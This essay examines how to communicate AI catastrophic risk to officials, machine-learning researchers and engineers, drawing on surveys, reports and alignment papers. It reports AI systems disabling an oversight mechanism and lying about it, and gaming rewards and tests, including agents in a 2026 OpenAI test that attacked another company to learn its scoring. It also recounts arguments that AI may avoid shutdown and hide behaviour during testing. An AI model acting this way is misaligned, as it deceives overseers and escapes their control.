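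The writers grade each risk by the kind of evidence behind it. There is robust real-world evidence of harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for risks from future systems comes more from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The writers also include details that weaken a finding. For example, they report that AI models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but also that researchers had told the models to achieve their goal "at all costs". A campaigner would be tempted to leave out that instruction, but a sceptic who later found it would stop trusting the other findings.

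The writers take similar care with disagreement, tracing the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about future systems' abilities, behaviour and deployment. An official can then see which new evidence ought to change her mind. But "some" experts could mean a handful or most of the field, so she can't tell how many hold each view. A survey figure would have helped, such as the major 2023 survey of AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control.

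Ministers used the report to promote their own priorities. Britain's AI minister wrote a foreword about trust, adoption and prosperity, and India's technology minister wrote one about fair access to AI. Neither foreword mentioned loss of control. The United States had backed the first report in 2025. It commented on drafts of the second but then declined to endorse it and gave no public reason.

A careful report also goes out of date. This one covers research published before December 2025, when the troubling behaviour it describes under "loss of control" came mostly from laboratory tests. By summer 2026, AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real companies. Anyone who cites the report should give the date of its evidence.

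### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Two years after the statement, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, tried a very different style. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, presents advanced AI as a matter of national security.

Hendrycks and colleagues' central argument is that a country hurrying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project. Every other country is in danger if the builder loses control of the AI, and may be dominated if the builder keeps control. Fear of sabotage should therefore discourage any country from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

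The argument is cleverly designed for its audience, whether or not the nuclear analogy holds. A defence official who thinks loss of control is fantasy can ignore the first half and reach the same conclusion from the second. The drawback is that loss of control becomes another reason to threaten a rival, when it could have been a reason for everybody to slow down.

Defence vocabulary also changes how a proposal sounds. Reviewers attacked Yudkowsky and Soares for saying that countries should be ready to bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters" in their opening summary. The two cases differ in more than style, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe what rivals might do to deter each other, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to enforce a treaty. But a legislator who approves the phrase should know that a kinetic strike on a building usually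 means bombing it.

The paper expresses certainty less carefully than the international report does. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the leading AI powers. In the executive summary, the world is "already approaching" something like it, and in the introduction it "could emerge". An aide who copied the abstract's wording into a speech would be making a much stronger claim than one who copied the introduction's.

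Three analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, replied to the paper within weeks. They doubted that countries could see one another's progress clearly enough, or sabotage it reliably enough, for the threat to keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens, while MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a guess about another country's progress. These objections address the strategy itself, which the analysts could criticize without first having to interpret a parable. The paper's less dramatic proposals have met less resistance. It recommends chips that can report their location, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring the same idea, though others had proposed it too.

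| Document | Length | Treatment of uncertainty | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | One sentence | None | That the risk be a global priority |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | About 220 pages | Graded risk by risk | Nothing specific |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Over 30 pages | Varies between sections | Deterrence, control of AI chips and domestic chip-making |

### What readers take "likely" to mean

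Official bodies define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range as 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. US intelligence agencies use 55–80%.

Readers disagree widely about what probability words mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts what the words in them mean. On average they took "possible" to mean a 35% chance, "likely" 59% and "very likely" 79%, but individual answers covered almost the whole probability scale. The forecasters were no more consistent, even though they work for the same service and write the same forecasts. Among 19 of them, "possible" ranged from 2% to 50% and "likely" from 8% to 64%, and more than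 half put "likely" at 50% or below.

Putting figures beside the words helps a good deal. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by how far it overlapped with the official range:

overlap = width of the shared range / width of the two ranges combined

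If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

Readers who saw only the words averaged an overlap of 32%. The average was 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, but only 39% when readers were given a link to a table of definitions, largely because fewer than half of them opened it. A key at the back of a report is therefore not much use.

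For AI risk, this problem is worst with low probabilities. Suppose a writer thinks the chance of extinction is about 5%. If she calls it "possible", readers like the Scottish ones will take it to mean 35%. If she calls it "unlikely", readers like those in Wintle and colleagues' study will take it to mean between 22% and 29%. Both words suggest a risk several times higher than she means, though people may interpret them differently when the subject is extinction. It would be safer to write, "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought this unlikely (median estimate 5%), but their answers varied widely."

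Many officials dislike such figures because they make a judgement look like a measurement. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit objected for the same reason when their director introduced numbers, but he reported that they got used to them and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements. Vague words also have a drawback. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, an experiment in several countries, found that a message seemed less certain when it expressed uncertainty in words than when it used numbers. Writers can best guard against false precision by saying who made the estimate and how.

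A long argument can have an unlikely conclusion even when each step is likely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system would not help criminals carry out cyberattacks. That part has seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), while 90% confidence in each gives only 48% confidence in the conclusion. The same arithmetic applies to an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a writer who calls every step "very likely" should multiply the probabilities before calling the conclusion likely.

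### A chance of harm or a chance of safety

A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding one are the same forecast, but people may respond to them differently, as they did in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment. Expertise evidently gives limited protection against this effect. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they read that 90% of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84% chose it, but only half did when they read that 10% die.

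Words have a similar effect even without figures. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its success was "quite uncertain". Other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, readers disagreed more about the meaning of "unlikely" than about the meaning of "likely".

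No study appears to have tested whether legislators respond differently to AI risk stated as a chance of harm or as a chance of safety. A campaigner will naturally state the chance of harm and a company the chance of safety, so an official who reads both may think they conflict. Giving the two figures together ("about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and so a 95% chance of avoiding it") adds a few words and removes the suspicion of a trick. It may also make the warning less alarming, which a campaigner has to be willing to accept.

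### Does catastrophic language distort policy?

Some policy analysts think catastrophic language does harm whatever figures accompany it. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, made this argument to a US Senate forum on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She objected to "God-like AI", a phrase the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times* that April. She argued that religious metaphors portray scientists as arrogant, convey no facts and play down the benefits of research. People had also feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and stopping physics research to avoid the possibility would have been a mistake.

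The Large Hadron Collider is a poor precedent for AI. When people feared it would create dangerous black holes, physicists had a strong reply: cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions on Earth and elsewhere for billions of years without such a disaster. We have no comparable record for machines more capable than people.

Omaar is also less dismissive of the risk than her examples suggest. She accepts that policymakers can't tell which experts are right and should prepare for the possibility that the worried ones are. She proposes an institute to define human-level AI, devise tests for it and plan a response, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. That comparison also evokes science fiction, and tests would be an unreliable warning for systems that can recognise when they are being tested. But her objection is mostly to vocabulary, and a writer can meet it by avoiding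 references to gods, as the 2023 statement does while still mentioning extinction.

Her strongest claim is that apocalyptic language only hinders good-faith work on the risks. She offers no evidence for it, and Hogarth's own experience doesn't fit it well. Two months after his article, the British government chose him to lead a new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. He might have got the job without using the phrase, but using it didn't disqualify him.

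A better version of the objection is that if everyone might die, almost any measure can seem proportionate, including a hasty one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Alarming language pushes readers towards the first mistake, but a calm tone isn't neutral either, because it pushes them towards the second. A writer can guard against both by saying what a measure would achieve if the catastrophe never came. For example, testing AI systems before release would still catch some that help criminals hack into hospitals. A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to defend that way, so its supporters have to argue that the danger alone justifies it.

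## Writing for machine-learning researchers and engineers

Machine-learning researchers tend to ask first how a harm would come about, while a minister can act on a warning without knowing exactly how. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted answering the 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". A calmer tone would not have satisfied him, because he wanted to know what the AI was supposed to be capable of, when, and how that would lead to everyone's death.

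### Engineering and philosophy

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes this difference in taste in *More is Different for AI* (2022), where he separates two ways of thinking about the risks. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or that are small but likely to grow. People who take the philosophical approach start from the limit of very capable systems and use thought experiments that would be implausible for anything that exists today.

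Engineers and philosophers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Both expect badly chosen objectives to cause more trouble as AI improves, but the engineers point to Facebook's recommender system and the philosophers to abstract arguments about superintelligence. Both also worry about AI failing in unfamiliar situations, but the philosophers see a self-driving car's mistakes as a temporary problem that more data will fix. They worry more about situations for which people can't provide data even in principle.

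Steinhardt put the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at about 0%. His defence of it is a good model for writers because it starts from evidence that engineers accept. AI systems have repeatedly changed in kind, not just in degree, as developers made them larger. Anyone who extrapolates only from today's systems will miss such changes, so engineers have a reason to take some thought experiments seriously. Steinhardt also criticises the philosophers for underrating how much experiments on current systems can reveal about future ones.

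Some of Steinhardt's readers disliked the division. One pointed out that AI research has always drawn on both traditions. Another argued that people worried about existential risk don't take a broad engineering approach, because they treat every safety problem as a possible research problem in machine learning.

### Two technical restatements

Six years earlier, Steinhardt had co-written the best-known example of the engineering approach, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of real AI systems. It mentions superintelligence mainly to explain why it leaves the topic out. It argues that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

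"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, which is a harmful side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision, which is reward hacking. The other three problems are how to supervise the robot when people can't check every decision, how to let it experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and how to keep it safe when it moves from an office to a factory.

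For side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggest several remedies and explain how each might fail. The simplest is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

reward = reward for the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how much the room has changed, and λ sets how much that matters. The robot now has a reason to spare the vase, but also to stop a person from moving a chair. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly goes still while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

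By this point in the paper, a researcher has a definition to criticize and could start an experiment that afternoon, without having been asked to believe anything about extinction. That probably helped the paper with its audience, but she could work on its vase example for a whole career without learning how worried some of its writers are. In September 2026 one of them, Paul Christiano, said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

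Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, kept the large claim and rebuilt the argument for it. They thought most earlier writing was too abstract, and that the writing that did discuss deep learning was informal and hardly engaged with the research. So they assume that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at or above human level on a wide range of mental tasks, much as they built GPT-4. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of data, then adjust it using people's ratings of what it does. The argument goes roughly like this:

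1. People reward what looks good to them. In one experiment, a robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.
2. A system that knows how people check its work could save such tricks for occasions when nobody will notice. Penalising the ones that people catch may teach it to be subtler.
3. Training may also produce goals that carry over to new situations but differ from the intended ones. Agents that had learned to collect keys for opening boxes went on collecting keys when there were too few boxes left to open.
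4. A system with such goals would have reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and hide both tendencies during testing.

Each step in Ngo and colleagues' argument uses a result or training method that the reader can look up. They also define their most disputed term. By their definition, a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. A researcher can use that definition without deciding whether a machine really wants anything. Ngo and colleagues admit that much of the argument is conjecture, but defend making it now because new abilities can appear in AI systems with little warning.

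*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* became more cautious over time. Ngo's first version restated older arguments for people who know machine learning, and it said that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. The later paper says they "could" learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. In the abstract that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the subject has become "the technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems". Reviewers may have asked for the changes, or the writers may have become less sure. Either way, somebody who reads only the ICLR abstract will take away a weaker claim.

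### What 28 conference authors preferred

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, selected at random from people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Most researchers had not yet used anything like ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the table, 1 is the best rating, and pieces with the same number did about equally well.

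| Overall place | Piece | Liking | Agreement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, posts on how AI changes with scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
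| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 4 | not given | 4 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, why alignment could be hard | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns thought the three lowest-rated pieces were great, as did many people already worried about AI risk. The essay that a worried writer likes best may therefore be a poor choice to send to a colleague.

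Steinhardt's four posts, the researchers' favourite, barely argue for existential risk. A commenter noted that they hardly reach the subject before the last post, and that an article about something else could have ranked first. Researchers may have disliked the claim itself, in which case better style would not have helped much. Gates and Burns also didn't measure whether any of the pieces changed the researchers' minds.

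Style, content and the author's status varied together. Carlsmith's talk is philosophical, its author is a philosopher, and its title mentions existential risk, so any of these could explain why it came last. Two other results help a little to separate these causes. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, yet he came sixth, so a strong technical record isn't enough. Gates was not an AI researcher and spoke at length about alignment and existential risk, yet came second. That talk reported interviews with AI researchers, including their objections, which may have made the subject more acceptable, but the participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey. A better test would show researchers the same text under different names, with and without the passage on extinction.

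### Four readings for 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field assigned participants readings at random and measured their opinions before and after. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

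Each participant read one of four short texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid essay about the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Another was Russell's argument from the earlier pilot, and a third was an old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The control text was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

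Only 87 people continued past the reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any text, and the vivid essay and the control article produced similar responses. Field suggests that the experts had settled worldviews that are hard to shift, which may be true. But with about 22 readers per text, the study could have missed all but a very large effect. The study is decent evidence that five minutes of reading doesn't transform an expert's opinion, but weak evidence about which style works better.

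Participants found Russell's text slightly more convincing than the others. Asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from past progress. One said that by the same logic, transistors would eventually shrink below the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. A writer who shows these readers a rising graph should also explain why the trend might continue and what could stop it.

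### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field also asked the experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals sharing sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
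| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The detailed version must be right, because 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. Quoting the abstract therefore understates the experts' familiarity with the term.

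Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and recommends that communicators start with the basic concepts.

The correlation doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes doubt, because worry could just as easily lead people to read the research. The safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship, probably also produced part of the pattern, since they know the terms and chose their jobs because they worry. The link is also fairly weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A better test would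 be to teach the concepts to a randomly chosen group of researchers and compare them with the rest. Field's readings were a small step towards this and had no clear effect.

People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, a claim close to instrumental convergence. 43% had either never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" or only heard of it. This is the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data, a routine part of machine learning. Writers should describe how something happens and add the technical name only if the reader will need it later.

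### What researchers believe

Machine-learning researchers see a substantial chance of catastrophe but rarely name it as their main worry. After its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5%, and the mean was 18%.

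Writing that "researchers' estimates doubled" would be true but misleading. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and only 51% gave an estimate of 10% or more. If a few dozen people had written 5% instead, the median would still have been below 10%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used an open question and got very different results. In summer 2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 5% hype. Adding the 4% who named alignment and control and the 1% who named human disempowerment brings the total for answers about losing control to about 8% at most.

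The two surveys are consistent, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The public shows the same gap between belief and priority. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). If a reader doubts that AGI is possible, a writer has to address that doubt before discussing AGI's goals, or the argument will sound like more hype.

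The two teams also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads its survey, replies that the rival survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey (7,595 of 99,516), and the analysis included only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts' rate fell to 10% in its latest round, so readers can't assume that either survey represents the whole field.

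Wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. A writer who quotes one of these dates should quote the question too.

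Newer surveys are smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" here included financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower bar than extinction. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years, though 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development of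 the most advanced AI. With 103 respondents, each of the poll's figures could be off by about ten points.

### Incidents and arguments

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same researchers before and after the incidents of summer 2026, so we don't know whether those events changed more minds than arguments had. AI Impacts collected its latest data well before the incidents, and reports of the Cybernews poll include no earlier round for comparison.

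Researchers' accounts suggest that experience strongly affects their views of AI progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves itself. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher explained the difference by "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", as people inside the companies had seen predictions of failure repeatedly turn out to be wrong.

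However, selection and social pressure could explain much of this divide. Strong believers often leave universities for the companies, and company leaders encourage staff to discuss the subject. A doctoral student said that academics who raise it risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another researcher mentioned fears of losing funding. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have investors to please. Given the social pressure in universities, an academic may respond better to a private conversation than to a question in front of her department.

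In 22 of the 25 interviews, the researchers discussed milestones or evidence that might change their views. Eight mentioned coding ability, and five mentioned demonstrations such as an AI discovering a new algorithm. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether such results changed their views as much as they had expected. Anyone writing to a sceptical colleague can likewise ask what evidence would change her mind and send that instead of a favourite essay.

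Some senior researchers say results changed their views. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to AI that improves itself, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Outsiders can't inspect those results, so they have to trust him, which researchers are especially reluctant to do. Pachocki also signed a paper with a less assertive title, Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Its other authors include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Those names should help if respected names matter to researchers, but they don't replace an argument researchers can check.

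Personal estimates of the probability of extinction are a poor substitute for explaining how AI could cause it, particularly when quoted without their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports several. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A researcher will notice that a list of "10%, 50% and 70%" compares answers to different questions.

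The best material for this audience may be the OpenAI incident itself, because it closely resembles a problem from 2016. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes what outside investigators found. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them so that they could outwit it. That is reward hacking, like the cleaning robot that switches off its vision, only in a real company's systems. For machine-learning researchers, a warning could now begin:

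> In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked another company, mainly to learn how the test scored them. We think this was reward hacking, because cheating raised the score more easily than doing the task. The attack doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. We expect more capable systems to hide such behaviour better, and we conjecture that in the worst case people could permanently lose control of them. We'd doubt that conjecture if reward hacking became rarer as models improved, without any special effort to prevent it.

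The passage gives an event, an explanation and a conjecture, in that order, and the reader can tell them apart. It includes the worst case, which Amodei and colleagues left out, but only after giving a mechanism. A sceptic can accept the first three sentences, reject the rest, and still learn from the last one what evidence to look for.

### Working engineers

Researchers who publish are much easier to survey than the engineers who build and run AI products. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading conferences or in one leading journal, O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had posted papers online, and Gates and Burns sampled conference authors. An engineer who maintains an insurance company's chatbot is unlikely to appear in any of these samples. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less than they used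 to.

The evidence suggests that researchers in industry differ from academics mostly in degree. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than those at universities to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), and more likely to think the public worries too much. But about the same share of each group named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

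Field's sample included 18 people from industry. On average, they agreed more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), but they also disagreed more strongly that safety work wastes time (1.86 versus 2.29). With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an engineer who finds talk of extinction overblown will oppose safety work.

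Interviews with AI company staff are vivid, but the people interviewed are not typical of staff. Palisade Research has published 12 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

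Warnings about AI written as incident reports may suit engineers better than warnings written as philosophy or a research agenda. Many engineers already write such reports after an outage, explaining what failed, why nobody caught it and what to change. A warning could start with the attack on Hugging Face and end with a change the reader's own team could make, such as limiting what an agent can reach during a test. No study appears to have tested this approach with engineers.

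## Keeping one message consistent across audiences

A campaigner may write separately to voters, ministers and engineers, but she can't control who reads what. A minister's aide can find her leaflet to voters with one search. If the leaflet says AI will kill everybody and her brief to the minister mentions only "emerging risks", the aide will conclude that the campaigner either exaggerated to the voters or held something back from the minister, and will have less reason to trust either text.

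### Texts that reached another audience

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public, but specialists judged it too. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI planned a short, popular book and a detailed online reference for the complexities the book would leave out. That division makes sense as long as specialists consult the reference.

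In November 2025, however, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company that aims to automate work, replied to critics who say such efforts will destroy the world. They chose the book as the single text to answer, calling it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but complained that it offered parables and vague theory instead of the evidence they had expected. Opponents often pick an easy target, as these perhaps did, so a popular version should contain at least the main evidence, even if most of its readers would accept the argument without it.

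After JD Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares writes that some of his friends thought Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares himself was glad that Vance was discussing the real issues. The scenario involves both an AI takeover and a race with China, so a reader who already fears China could take it as a reason to hurry, though the interview doesn't show whether Vance did.

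### Telling everyone the worst risk

ControlAI and MIRI think people who fear extinction should say so to every audience. García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's background, such as whether they had studied computer science, affected a meeting more than their party did. She advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," and warns that anyone who changes a message to avoid upsetting a listener gives up the chance to convince that listener and loses their trust once the inconsistency comes out.

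MIRI gives three reasons for its bluntness. First, many other groups already seek compromise, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but offer a "watered-down version" in public. Second, audiences notice when somebody is managing them. Third, MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, which it thinks nobody will accept without hearing the full reason for it. The third reason is the most convincing, since someone who has heard only that AI might help terrorists has little reason to support a global halt. This reason matters less to a writer who only wants safety tests.

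Soares adds that people who sound ashamed of a belief teach their listeners to treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that he feared superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

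That is one anecdote, and Soares's other evidence on bluntness is mixed. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly.

Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The friend, who helped write it, thinks a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares had advised making it much more explicit about extinction. He points to Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who said that AI regulation would protect big companies or help China. Soares thinks this shows that politicians didn't realise the bill was about a threat to everyone's lives. He argues that if its supporters believed in that threat, it looked suspicious to ask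 for little more than annual safety reports.

Soares understates what the bill required, since developers also had to be able to shut their models down. Vance and Cruz are also weak examples, since neither had a vote in California, where the legislature passed the bill. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one critic couldn't see who would have switched to supporting a tougher version. The critic also thought politicians had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because campaigners had become braver. Soares recalled saying at the time that his advice would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

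The Harvard talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* persuaded many newcomers, though none of the self-described experts. This result and ControlAI's signatures both count against the usual objection that bluntness drives people away. MIRI accepts that its bluntness may lead some people to stop inviting it to meetings. Soares distinguishes between what a speaker says and how they say it, and agrees that a speaker who seems arrogant can cause a backlash.

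Bluntness also carries the risk that people may borrow MIRI's words without sharing its beliefs. A commenter who disagrees with Soares about a lot recommended working out what you do believe and saying it without embarrassment, even if it is only that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another considered someone who puts the risk at 25%. That person might think a badly designed halt would make things worse, and so couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without saying how.

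### Starting with nearer harms

Extinction came last in a message test by the Seismic Foundation and its co-authors. They then argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for starting with nearer harms, to create "policy demand" for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

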